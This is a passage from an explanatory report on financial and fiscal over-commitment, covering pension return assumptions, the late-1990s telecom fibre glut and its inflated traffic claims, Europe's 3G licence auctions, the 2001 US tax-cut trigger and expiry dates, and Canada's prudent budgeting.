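|---|---|---|---|
| CalPERS | About 1999 to 2009 | 3.1% | 7.75% |
| Median public fund | 25 years to June 2014 | 8.8% | 7.75% |
| Average public plan | 10 years to June 2026 | 8.69% | 6.9% |
| CalPERS | 20 years to June 2026 | 6.81% | 6.8% |

NASRA's *Public Pension Plan Investment Return Assumptions* (2014) gives the 25-year return figure that plan officials often cite, which covers the whole boom of the 1990s. Over the ten years to June 2014, the median fund earned less than it assumed. The ten years to 2026 start well after the 2008 crash and include a long rise in share prices.

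CalPERS (2026) reported in July that its 20-year return was 6.81%, almost exactly its current assumption. But funds budgeted on their assumptions at the start of the period, when the average was about 8.1%. A dollar grows to $4.75 in 20 years at 8.1% and to $3.73 at 6.81%, so a fund that counted on the average assumption and earned CalPERS's return would have about a fifth less than it expected.

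Employers have paid for the shortfall by raising their contributions to public pensions from 9.3% of payroll in 2001 to a record 31.83% now, according to Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026). Only 9.42 points of that go towards new benefits, and the rest goes towards past shortfalls. Equable estimated that 253 large plans were 85.0% funded in June 2026 and $1.13 trillion short, their best position since 2009, after four years of above-target returns. Christensen and Myers (2026), in *State and local governments report $1.55 trillion in net pension liabilities*, give a larger total, based on what governments themselves have reported.

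Equable also estimated that 8% to 10% of the plans' assets are in AI companies, which it said is probably an undercount. If those companies lost half their value and nothing else fell, the average funded ratio would drop from 85% to about 81%, where it was a year earlier. In the crash of 2000 to 2002, though, the wider market fell too. AI could also affect the taxes that pay for contributions, and medical advances could help retirees live longer, so Equable warned that several of these changes could hurt a plan at once.

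### Which rate should a pension fund use?

Financial economists say the rate used to value a debt should reflect how certain the borrower is to pay it. A government that must pay $100 in 20 years owes the same amount whether it has saved in bonds, in shares or not at all. But under the method public plans use, a fund that moves from bonds to shares can raise its assumed return, which immediately lowers the amount it reports owing even though the pensions it must pay are the same.

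In the Pension Research Council's *Unfunded Pension Debts of U.S. States Still Exceed $3 Trillion*, Rauh argued that governments should value pensions like default-free government bonds because they have to pay them whatever happens to the investments. The official shortfall was about $1 trillion, with a median assumed return of 7.75%, and his method put it at over $3 trillion. His method counts only the benefits that workers have earned so far at their current salaries, which lowers the total, but its lower discount rate raises it by much more.

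In 1999, long-term Treasury bonds paid about 6%. If benefits were due in 15 years on average, valuing them at that rate instead of CalPERS's 8.25% would have raised the amount owed by 37%. The best-funded plan would have dropped from 139.7% funded to about 102%, because almost all of its surplus came from counting in advance the extra return that CalPERS expected for taking risk. A plan that was 100% funded would have dropped to 73%.

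Ups and downs in the market also make a fund grow more slowly than it would if it earned the same average return every year. If a fund earns 28% one year and loses 12% the next, its average return is 8%, but $100 grows to only $112.64, or 6.1% a year. If this pattern continued for 20 years, the $21 set aside for the worker's $100 would grow to about $71. Researchers at Stanford University (2010) estimated that, because of this effect, a plan reporting a funded ratio of 100% had a more than even chance of failing to cover its liabilities.

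Plan officials reply that governments last long enough to wait for markets to recover. Investment earnings pay for most public pension benefits, so a fund that ignored them would charge today's taxpayers too much. At a discount rate of 4%, the government would set aside $46 for the $100 promise. If the fund then earned 7%, it would end up with $177, and later taxpayers or workers would get the extra $77. Events in 1999 suggest that a legislature might spend such a surplus.

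Both sides have a point, because the two rates serve different purposes. Discounting at a safe rate measures how much the government has promised, and is better for deciding whether a fund can afford to raise benefits. An expected return can be a reasonable basis for planning contributions, as long as somebody can cover a shortfall. NASRA (2024), in a later edition of *Public Pension Plan Investment Return Assumptions*, accepts that a lasting shortfall means higher contributions, lower benefits or both. Where the law protects benefits as strongly as California's does, a lasting shortfall mostly means higher contributions.

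### When the people choosing the rate gain from it

An assumed return is an estimate, so the people who choose it have some room to pick a convenient one. Daniel Bergstresser, Mihir Desai and Joshua Rauh looked for signs that companies did this with their pension plans, in a study summarised in NBER's *Pension Assumptions and Earnings Manipulation* (2004). Under the US accounting rules of the time, a company included the expected return on its pension fund in its yearly profit and spread any difference from the actual return over later years. A company with a $10 billion fund could therefore add $100 million to its reported profit by raising its assumption from 8% to 9%.

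"Earnings Manipulation, Pension Assumptions, and Managerial Investment Decisions" found that companies assumed higher returns when they were preparing to buy other firms and when managers were exercising stock options, both times when a higher share price is useful. Assumptions were also more aggressive where they had a bigger effect on reported earnings, and where earnings were close to an important threshold. Some managers may have been optimistic about both their own firms and the stock market, but that would not explain why the optimism was greatest where it added most to profits.

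The assumptions also affected how companies invested. A rise of a quarter of a percentage point in the assumed return was associated with about five percentage points more of the pension fund being invested in shares, so a convenient estimate could lead a fund to take more risk.

City officials in California had a similar incentive to choose an optimistic figure. After SB 400, local police and firefighters sought the Highway Patrol's pension formula, and CalPERS offered to assign higher values to cities' assets to help cover the cost of better pensions. *Did CalPERS Fail to Disclose Costs of Historic Bump in Pension Benefits?*, from the California Policy Center, a group critical of public pension spending, examines the estimate Pacific Grove received in 2000. The new benefits would require contributions of 25.1%, 20.0% or 6.2% of payroll, depending on how CalPERS valued the city's assets,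 and the city chose the 6.2% option.

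## The telecom investment boom of the late 1990s

In the two years to mid-2001, companies laid 100 million miles of optical fibre around the world at a cost of $35 billion. Only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The telecom companies had counted on internet traffic to pay for the cables, much as CalPERS had counted on the stock market to pay for pensions. Traffic roughly doubled every year, growing faster than any other communications service, but many of the companies had planned for growth of more than 1,000% a year.

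### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The claim became famous through the U.S. Department of Commerce's April 1998 report *The Emerging Digital Economy*. The department credited it to UUNet, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance lines that connect smaller networks. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) points out that elsewhere in the report, the only source for the same figure was a telephone interview with someone at the market-research firm J.D. Power.

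The figure had once been about right. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimated that traffic on US backbones rose from 16 terabytes in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, doubling roughly every 112 days. Web browsers and flat monthly fees had just brought the public online. Traffic had doubled about once a year before 1995, and it was doing so again by 1997. In October 1998, during the boom, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, who worked at the phone company AT&T, had already put growth at about 100% a year in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998).

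Over three years, traffic grows nearly 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days and eightfold if it doubles every year. The table compares their estimates with the traffic implied by the popular claim, with both starting from the same level in December 1997.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
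| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 5 million–8 million |

The estimates are rough, because most companies kept their traffic figures secret, but no plausible error could explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Simple arithmetic would also have shown that the claim was false. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have grown almost 17 million times by the end of 2000. Shared among 500 million users, that traffic would have averaged about 1.5 megabits a second per user, around the clock. Most users had modems that carried at most 0.028 megabits a second and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

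### Why nobody corrected it

Sidak (2003), in *The Failure of Good Intentions*, lists dozens of people and organisations that repeated the claim, including Vice President Al Gore, the equipment maker Lucent and, in April 2001, Congressman Mike Pence. Each repetition made the claim look better founded. When the Associated Press reported the figure in 1998, it attributed it to the government, although it was a company's estimate about its own market.

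Rivals had reasons to believe it. When AT&T was a monopoly, it published its traffic data to persuade regulators to approve its expansion plans. Hecht explains in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that the data became a trade secret after competition arrived, and no carrier knew how much traffic the others had. The government had measured the internet backbone carefully while funding it, but that ended in 1995. WorldCom carried about 37% of US backbone traffic by 2000, so it seemed best placed to know.

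Nearly all of the WorldCom executives' statements about growth from 1998 to 2000 seemed to refer to network capacity rather than traffic, according to *off-topic* (Odlyzko 2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers. At the end of 2000, UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. People familiar with UUNet told the *Wall Street Journal* that it routinely counted capacity as traffic (Dreazen, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*). WorldCom denied any intention to mislead and said its growth figure reflected orders from internet providers. Still, anyone who took the figure as a measure of demand was treating one company's construction as a reason for others to build.

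Many engineers knew that the claim about traffic growth was false. Young's *off-topic* (2010), a reply in the same discussion, quotes Odlyzko's summary of what they told him. Veterans at large networks were sure of this by the late 1990s, but some had not wanted to contradict a colleague in front of outsiders. The claim was also useful in budget fights, because nobody examined expansion plans closely if the internet was exploding. AT&T's internet division told customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year until Odlyzko, who also worked for AT&T, met its managers at the end of 2000. He expected them to be pleased, since AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold a year, faster than the market. Several seemed disappointed, because the story that they were falling behind had helped them get money.

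Engineers at small, new companies had better reasons to accept the claim. One reported that traffic at his business had grown 1,000-fold in two years.

### How sound plans added up to a glut

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local and long-distance phone companies and cable operators enter one another's markets, and required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that changes in regulation and technology together set off the boom, which they date from 1997. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks. Gerena, who interviewed a telecom consultant in Washington for the Richmond Federal Reserve, reports that companies there laid fibre next to cables others had laid a month earlier, until the mayor imposed a moratorium on digging.

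Suppose a route carries 100 units of traffic today and will carry 800 in three years. Ten companies each aim for a fifth of that market and build 160 units. A 20% share is a reasonable goal for any one company, so a lender looking at a single business plan would see nothing wrong. Together they build 1,600 units, twice what the route needs, although every company forecast the traffic correctly. If all ten instead expect traffic to double every 100 days, each builds about 40,000 units, and the total is about 500 times what the route needs.

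Cheaper optical equipment made this worse. In the mid-1990s the best systems in service sent 2.5 gigabits a second through a fibre. Wavelength-division multiplexing, which reached the market in 1996, sends many colours of light through one fibre, each carrying its own signal. In early 1998 Lucent promised a system with 40 colours at 10 gigabits a second each, or 400 in total, 160 times as much. Every company with a cable on a route could therefore multiply its capacity without digging.

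Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, US companies increased the total length of their long-distance fibre fivefold, and the capacity of each fibre rose about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold (Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*). Demand grew even more slowly than internet traffic because the internet used only 10% of US long-distance bandwidth in 1997. Voice calls used 45% and were growing 10% a year, and corporate data networks used 45% and were growing 40% a year.

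On those figures, internet traffic that doubled every year would raise total demand about fourfold in four years, which is what happened. If traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have left a severe shortage. James Crowe, head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand for several years, which would have been true if traffic had been growing at that faster rate.

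The idea that any new capacity would fill up also reassured some investors. The Salomon Smith Barney analyst Jack Grubman compared bandwidth to an attic, which people fill no matter how large it is. Coffman and Odlyzko tested the idea on the British academic network, which doubled its link to the United States in May 1998 and announced that users had quickly taken up the new capacity. The network's own statistics showed that traffic had risen by less than a third, and that weekday use of the link had fallen from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%.

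### Suppliers that lent to their customers

Many of the new companies had no profits, so equipment makers lent them the money to buy equipment, an arrangement called vendor finance. For example, if a start-up ordered $100 million of equipment from Lucent, Lucent might lend it the $100 million or guarantee a bank loan. Lucent would report a $100 million sale, but it would lose money if the start-up didn't attract enough traffic to repay the loan.

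By September 2000 Lucent had committed up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to customers. Nortel, its Canadian rival, had committed about $3 billion. Lucent had agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which connected office buildings by radio. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar went bankrupt within weeks.

When a supplier lends customers the money to buy its equipment and traffic disappoints, the customers stop ordering and stop repaying at the same time. The collateral is then worth little, because other failed companies are selling the same equipment. During the boom, investors took the suppliers' rising sales as evidence of demand for bandwidth, although the suppliers' own loans had financed some of those sales.

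In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, charged Lucent with improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in fiscal year 2000, and the company settled.

### Capacity swaps

When real customers became scarce, some network owners sold capacity to one another. Suppose two companies each pay the other $100 million for the right to use part of its network for 20 years. The payments cancel out, and neither company gains a new customer. But if each records its sale as revenue immediately and its purchase as capital expenditure (capex), spread over 20 years at $5 million a year, both report an extra $95 million of profit in the first year.

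Investigators said that Qwest, a large US carrier, had booked its swaps this way, according to CRN's *Qwest Communications Restates Nearly $1B in Revenue*. Qwest reported more than $1 billion of revenue from selling network capacity in 2001, and over two-thirds of those sales were swaps. Qwest could book the revenue immediately only if the buyer received a specific piece of the network and could not later exchange it for another route. Buyers wanted to be able to exchange routes, so Qwest employees promised this in side agreements that they hid from the company's own accountants, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest* (2002). In September 2002 Qwest announced that it would restate about $950 million of revenue.

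In its formal accounts, Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, usually spread the revenue from such sales over the life of the contract. But it also gave investors a "cash revenue" figure that included nearly the full price, and swaps contributed $720 million to this figure in the first half of 2001. In June 2000 one of its sales executives worried about "buying something we don't really need to trade for the revenue". Roy Olofson, a former vice president of finance, testified that he was surprised to hear an executive tell analysts there had been no swaps in the quarter (Los Angeles Times' *Global Swaps Misled, Data Show*).

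The companies said the swaps had helped them expand their networks and that their auditors had approved the accounting, according to EE World's *Lawmakers grill Global, Qwest, WorldCom brass*. Some swaps probably did fill gaps in their networks. But Global Crossing could not afford to connect roughly $1 billion of the capacity it had bought, and later tried to sell it for a small fraction of the price. Its sales staff were spending on swaps while its engineers were under orders to cut capital spending.

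### The crash

Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years to September 2002, so capacity that had cost $100 cost about $12. Once a cable is in the ground, carrying more traffic costs almost nothing, so a company with interest to pay will accept nearly any price rather than leave the cable idle. Bankruptcy did not stop the fall, because companies emerged without their debts and could undercut rivals still paying theirs.

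By then the industry was using 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States, according to the research firm TeleGeography. That figure exaggerates the waste. Digging was the expensive part, at an estimated $1 million a mile or more in cities (The Seattle Times, *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets*, 2002), so a careful company would lay spare strands while the trench was open. Some analysts in early 2002 doubted that there was a glut, since most routes between big cities were filling quickly (Fordahl, *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, 2002). That is hard to accept, because in mid-2002 the busiest internet route in the country, from New York to Washington, had a capacity of about 140 gigabits a second, and one fibre with the best equipment could carry 800.

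Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. According to a House committee, its investors lost $54 billion and nearly 10,000 of its employees lost their jobs. WorldCom followed in July with $41 billion of debt, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its accounting fraud totaled about $11 billion and included recording operating costs as capital expenditure. 360networks, XO Communications and several other carriers also went bankrupt. Level 3's shares lost more than 95% of their value, but the company survived after a group that included Warren Buffett invested $500 million.

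Worldwide, the industry had accumulated more than $1 trillion in debt, and its shares lost $4 trillion in value. Capital investment fell by half, and research and development declined sharply (Noam (2006)). The suppliers suffered most. JDS Uniphase, which made optical parts, cut its staff by more than half, and Nortel went from about 95,000 employees at the end of 2000 to fewer than 40,000 two years later.

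US telecom revenue rose 23%, from $246 billion in 1998 to $302 billion in 2001, and then slipped to $294 billion, according to slides from the University of Minnesota. In February 2002, a columnist wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *A Pause, Then Big Growth for Telecom* that revenue had more than doubled in four years and would double again in the next four. Coffman and Odlyzko had explained why traffic was a poor guide to income. At the end of 2000, US mobile phones carried at most about 1,500 terabytes a month, a small fraction of the traffic on the internet backbones, but their owners paid more than twice as much in total as internet users did.

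Cleland (2002), in *Global Crossing's Bankruptcy*, told Congress that the government was also to blame because its competition policies had encouraged unrealistic expectations. The Act helps explain why so many companies entered at once. But it did not require them to build long-distance lines beside their rivals' lines, and the traffic claim would have inflated plans under almost any rules.

### Europe's 3G licences

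European mobile companies made a similar bet in 2000, when they bought government licences to run third-generation (3G) networks, designed to carry internet data to phones. The British government auctioned five licences for £22.5 billion in April, and six companies paid the German government about €50.8 billion in August. The companies paid largely with borrowed money, years before any of them had a 3G service to sell, and both governments used the proceeds to reduce public debt.

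A treasury that cuts taxes because it expects faster growth bears the risk that the growth will not come. The British and German treasuries passed that risk to the bidders by selling licences, and kept the money whatever happened next. Bidders soon lost enthusiasm. When Switzerland held its auction in December 2000, only four bidders remained for four licences, so they had no need to compete. They paid about €20 per resident, compared with about €650 in Britain.

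3G worked, but European companies began to offer it only in 2003, and most people had little use for it until smartphones spread later in the decade. Quam, a joint venture of the Spanish and Finnish phone companies, closed its German business in 2002. Mobilcom, which had also won a German licence, gave it back in 2003. In Britain, BT split off its mobile division to reduce its debts.

Governments bore losses where they owned the telecom companies. France still owned most of France Télécom, which had borrowed heavily, mainly for takeovers but also for licences. In 2003 the state put €9 billion into the company.

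### Who gained from the spare capacity

The cables outlasted the companies that laid them. Sidak noted that even if regulators forced WorldCom to close, a buyer could take over its network and put its unused fibre into service. The Singaporean group ST Telemedia paid $250 million in 2003 for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had shed most of its old debt. US broadband lines rose from 2.8 million at the end of 1999 to an estimated 27 million four years later. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007. By then, the price of sending video across the country had fallen from 1999 levels that would have ruined them.

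This is why some people think overbuilding is socially useful, an argument they now also make about AI data centres. A company that builds a network keeps only part of the value, and its customers and the inventors of new services get the rest. Companies that count only their own profits will therefore build too little, and a bubble corrects this by persuading investors to pay for more. Odlyzko criticised the traffic claim but granted that it probably did some good by convincing people that the old ways of planning networks no longer applied. Engineers told him that the claim had pushed equipment makers and local phone companies to work faster in the mid-1990s, when it was still true.

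Critics reply that much of what users gained was what investors lost. If a carrier sells a $100 service for $12, the buyer is $88 better off and the carrier's owners and lenders are $88 worse off. Society as a whole gains only from the additional things people do because bandwidth is cheap.

Companies had also built in the wrong place. Long-distance lines had spare capacity, while homes and offices a few yards from a cable had no connection to it because the builders had run out of money for the last mile. By 2002, carrying all US backbone traffic cost only about $2 billion a year, so even free long-distance capacity would have done little to reduce the price of a home connection. Homes got broadband when cable and phone companies upgraded the lines that reached them.

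Carriers would also have lost little by waiting to lay more fibre. If each fibre could carry 100 times as much by 2001 as in 1997, and demand had grown only fourfold, the fibre already in the ground in 1997 could in principle have carried all the traffic with new equipment at each end. If the growth rates of 1997 had continued after 2001, demand would have needed about eight more years to catch up with potential capacity. If internet traffic had grown 40% a year, the rate that one WorldCom executive expected for 2003, demand would have needed about 15 years. Few lenders would wait that long for interest. In fact internet growth kept slowing, and *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (Odlyzko, 2017) described a long decline in the growth rate that was still under way.

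The Boston consultant Mark Bruneau estimated that US carriers spent at least $70 billion more from 1997 to 2002 than growth in traffic justified (*Boston Globe*, quoted in FNUSA). That money could have been used elsewhere. Lenders afterwards avoided the industry, and by late 2002 a new fibre company had almost no chance of raising money, however good its technology.

The critics' case is weakest where it assumes that the 100-fold improvement in optical equipment would have happened anyway. Investors funded optical start-ups because they expected enormous demand, and some of that money paid for the research that made each fibre carry more. Even so, a slower boom would probably have produced most of the same technology, with far less cable and debt. The first systems that sent many colours of light down one fibre were on sale in 1996, before most of the boom, and by 2001 many of the start-ups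 were offering nearly identical products.

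## Why some commitments could not be undone, and which safeguards worked

A telecom company that laid fibre in 1999 could not recover the cost of digging when bandwidth prices collapsed. If it had waited until 2002, it could have bought a bankrupt rival's cable for a fraction of what the cable had cost to lay. Waiting has value whenever a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on the way.

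### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the value of delaying an irreversible decision, using the example of a wilderness that could be developed but not restored. Delay lets people learn how much they value the land while they can still keep it. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by putting off such a decision. Economists who study companies developed a similar idea separately, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made it widely known. Fisher's 1997 paper, *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how the two approaches are related. Pindyck pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that with most investments, a company cannot get its money back but can usually wait before investing.

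Suppose an asset costs 100 and will prove to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds. Its average value is 110, so a company that buys now gains 10 on average. If the company instead waits a year to learn the value, and the price stays at 100, it can buy only if the asset is worth 180. It then gains 80 half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 40, or about 36 in today's money at a 10% discount rate. That is about 26 more than it gains on average by buying now.

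The company should still buy now if waiting a year would cost it more than that 26, either because it would lose earnings from the asset or because a rival would take its place in the market.

| The asset will be worth, with equal odds | Average gain from buying now | Average gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 180 or 40 | 10 | 36 |
| 220 or 0 | 10 | 55 |
| 180 or 90 | 35 | 36 |

Suppose two assets each cost 100. One is equally likely to be worth 220 or 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. Their average value is the same, but waiting to buy helps more with the first because the possible loss is bigger. If an asset will be worth at least 90, buying early can lose only 10, so waiting hardly helps.

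Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) that an investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the commitment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. He noted that it can be right to put off a project with a very large present value and to start one with a small present value at once.

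Waiting helps only if the news arrives soon and is reliable. Suppose that after a year the company has only a hint about the asset's value, and the hint is right 60% of the time. The asset is worth 124 on average after a good hint and 96 after a bad one, so the company buys only after a good hint. Its average gain from waiting is about 11, barely more than the 10 it would gain by buying at once.

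Congress was in this position on productivity in 2001. A year of new data moves a sensible estimate of the trend by only about a tenth of the gap, so a short delay would have taught Congress little about how long the boom would last. It would have learned more from tax receipts, which by the autumn of 2002 were clearly some $300 billion short of the projection.

A government also usually loses less by waiting than a company does. If Congress postpones a tax cut, the money pays down debt and saves interest, and Congress can still cut taxes the next year. A company that skips an auction for a 3G licence may not get another chance. But if lower taxes would have led firms to build factories, the country goes without those factories for as long as Congress waits.

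### What locks a commitment in

| What locks it in | Example | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and debt | Global Crossing's $12 billion of debt | Repayment, renegotiation or bankruptcy |
| Legal rights | Pensions protected by the California rule | A comparable new benefit, or a change in what the courts require |
| Voters' expectations | The income tax rates that Congress cut in 2001 | A vote to raise people's taxes |
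| Physical assets | Fibre under a street | A sale, at whatever price buyers will pay |

A company can escape debt faster than any of these other commitments, even though debt looks the firmest. Global Crossing shed most of its debt in bankruptcy and emerged within two years. Federal law does not let US states file for bankruptcy, so a state's pension promises can outlast a telecom company's bonds by decades.

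Voters' expectations have no legal force, and Congress could repeal a tax cut or a benefit at any time, but it rarely does. During the debate on the 2001 tax cut, Senator Chuck Hagel of Nebraska said that about two-thirds of the $1.9 trillion federal budget was already locked in (Congressional Record, 2001). Most of that money went to programmes such as Medicare, which Congress could change but did not want to. Hagel was arguing for a further cut in capital gains tax, and he expected growth to pay for the programmes.

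### The trigger that the Senate rejected

Eleven days after Greenspan suggested that Congress limit any tax cut if the surplus missed its targets, five senators from both parties proposed a rule for doing so (Bayh, 2001, *Bayh Release on 'Trigger' Mechanism to Preserve Surplus While Cutting Taxes*). At the end of each fiscal year, the government would check whether a minimum on-budget surplus remained and, if not, delay the next stage of the tax cut by a year. The senators justified the rule by pointing to the large errors in CBO's old projections for 2000.

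By May the proposal had become an amendment that would also have delayed increases in mandatory spending and limited discretionary spending. It needed 60 votes to get past the Senate's budget rules. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 118* records 49 votes for and 50 against, with five Republicans in favour and six Democrats opposed.

Some people who thought the tax cut was too large disliked the trigger too, because Congress had tried one before. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings laws of the 1980s were supposed to cut spending automatically whenever the deficit missed its target. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How to Avoid Over-Committing the Available Surplus* (2001) reported that the deficit missed the 1990 target by more than $250 billion. Brookings' *Don't Trust Those Triggers*, published the same month, described how officials got around the targets by using absurdly optimistic forecasts,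 declaring some spending off-budget, and moving payments from one year to the next and back again. When these tricks stopped working, Congress dropped the targets.

The laws may have done some good anyway. *Fashioning A Tax Cut Trigger* (Labonte 2002) cites their defenders' main evidence, a fall in discretionary spending from 10% of GDP in 1986 to 8.7% in 1990. The Cold War was also winding down then, so the laws probably don't account for the whole drop.

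Labonte also noted that a recession lowers tax revenue, so a simple trigger would cancel tax cuts just when the economy needed them. CBO estimated that the 2001 recession alone would cost the budget $148 billion in 2002. Congress could avoid this problem by tying the trigger to the structural surplus, an estimate of what the surplus would be if the economy were running at its full potential. But that estimate depends on a forecast of sustainable growth, and the trigger was supposed to protect against errors in such forecasts. Some supporters of the tax cut also worried that people unsure of getting the next rate cut would not work or save more in anticipation of it.

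The critics' other main objection was timing. Nearly all of the tax cut would be in effect by 2006, while most of the projected surplus came after that. If the surplus failed to appear in 2008, there would be no scheduled tax cuts left for a trigger to stop.

The surplus vanished almost immediately. By January 2002, CBO projected on-budget deficits in every year until 2010, and the actual deficits were much larger. If Congress had obeyed the trigger, the tax cut would have stayed near its 2002 cost of $38 billion a year instead of growing to about $135 billion by 2006. But Congress would probably not have obeyed it. In 2003, when the deficit was $378 billion, Congress brought forward the rate cuts scheduled for 2004 and 2006.

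### Expiry dates

The 2001 tax cut did have an expiry date, but Congress added it to comply with a Senate rule, not out of caution. Supporters passed the tax cut through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. The rule, known as the Byrd rule, bars "extraneous matter" from such bills, including provisions that add to deficits beyond the years the budget plan covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiration and Extension of the Individual Income Tax Cuts* explains that Congress made the whole law expire after 2010 to avoid breaking this rule.

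An expiry date reverses the usual advantage of existing law, since people who want to keep a tax cut have to pass a new bill. In 2010, with unemployment high, Congress extended the cuts to the end of 2012. They then lapsed for two days, until Congress restored most of them permanently on 2 January 2013. The change was backdated, so most people never noticed the lapse, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of the Tax Provisions in the American Taxpayer Relief Act* recounts.

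Making all the Bush tax cuts permanent would have cost $3.4 trillion over the next ten years. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Budget Deal Makes Permanent 82 Percent of President Bush’s Tax Cuts* (2013), Congress let $624 billion of that expire. Most of the $624 billion came from couples with taxable income above $450,000, whose top rate rose from 35% back to 39.6%. The expiry date therefore recovered about 18% of the cost, more than any other safeguard on the 2001 law.

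The tax cuts' expiration date also had a drawback. Because CBO's baseline follows current law, the official projections from 2001 to 2012 included revenue that would arrive only if Congress let taxes rise. Politicians could then choose which comparison to quote. Compared with the law as written, the 2013 act cut revenue by $3.9 trillion over ten years. The White House compared it with continuing every cut and said it raised $618 billion.

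Congress repeated the pattern with the 2017 tax cuts, which it made permanent in the 2025 reconciliation act. CBO expected the act to add $3.4 trillion to primary deficits by 2034, according to American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO’s Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). The Tax Policy Center (2026) argues that the Senate's decision to score the extension as free weakened the procedures that limit deficits. If an extension is scored as free, an expiry date no longer forces Congress to find the money for it.

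### Canada's deliberate caution

Critics of the trigger thought Congress should promise less. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities wanted Congress to hold a large part of the projected surplus in reserve, and Brookings published an argument that Congress should cut taxes only once the money had arrived or was about to arrive. Canada had been doing something similar since the mid-1990s.

Canada's federal debt fell from a peak of 68.4% of GDP in 1995–96 to 38.3% by 2004–05, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Concerns Over Transparency in Federal Fiscal Planning* (2006). The government reported its first surplus in almost 30 years in 1997–98 and then seven more in a row.

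Joyce (2009), in *Prudent Budgeting and Budgetary Process Effectiveness in Canada's Federal Government*, describes the method that the finance minister, Paul Martin, and his colleagues developed. They based each budget on the average of private economists' forecasts. From the resulting balance, they subtracted a contingency reserve of $3 billion (all figures are in Canadian dollars) and a further amount for "economic prudence", usually $1 billion for the coming year and $2 billion for the year after. They then shared out whatever was left. In the 2003 budget, the expected surplus for 2003–04 was $4 billion, so after the two deductions the government planned for a balance of zero. The government used any unneeded contingency reserve to pay down debt.

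The government also planned only two years ahead. In its 2000 budget, the Department of Finance Canada promised new spending and tax cuts only when it was reasonably certain it had the money. A House of Commons committee wanted more caution on borrowing costs and recommended assuming interest rates half a percentage point to a full point above the average private-sector forecast.

The method passed its first real test when the technology boom ended. In 2001–02, Canada ran a surplus of $8.2 billion while the United States was returning to deficit.

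It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the method. Mühleisen, Danninger and colleagues (2005), in *How Do Canadian Budget Forecasts Compare with Those of Other Industrial Countries?*, found that since 1995 Canada had underestimated its budget balance more than any other country in their comparison. They attributed a considerable part of this to growth that private forecasters had not expected either. From 1997–98 on, the balance averaged $5.6 billion a year better than the budget forecast, more than the official cushion.

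Officials had been adding a second, hidden cushion, which an independent review in 2005 called "implicit prudence", according to a briefing by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. Joyce explains that the balance is a small difference between two very large numbers, so a 1% error in revenue moves it by about $2 billion. Officials added the cushion because a deficit of any size would have been a political disaster, while an unexpectedly large surplus was merely embarrassing. He suggested judging the budget over several years, so that good and bad surprises could offset each other and a smaller cushion would be enough.

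Hiding caution in the budget made it less honest. Ministers hurried to spend money that turned up late in the year before the books closed, with little debate in Parliament. In 2004–05 the government reported a surplus of $1.6 billion. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives calculated in *CCPA forecasts large surpluses ahead, calls for increased transparency* that the surplus would have been over $6.5 billion if the government had not paid several large bills early.

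The rule's other weakness was that it limited how much the government could commit each year, but not for how long. Ministers spent the spare money on permanent measures, including a $100 billion package of tax cuts over five years in 2000 and later cuts in the national sales tax. By 2008 a new government had reduced the cushion to $2.3 billion. The private forecasts that the finance department collected for 2009 averaged 1.9% growth in GDP before adjusting for inflation, while the economist Don Drummond already expected a 3.2% fall. He told a parliamentary committee that the difference would add $15 billion to the deficit, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The deficit for 2009–10 came to about $56 billion. Canada's cushion was big enough for ordinary forecast errors but far too small for a financial crisis. The government still had plenty of room to borrow because it had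 paid off debt in the meantime.

### Rules in the Netherlands, Chile and Switzerland

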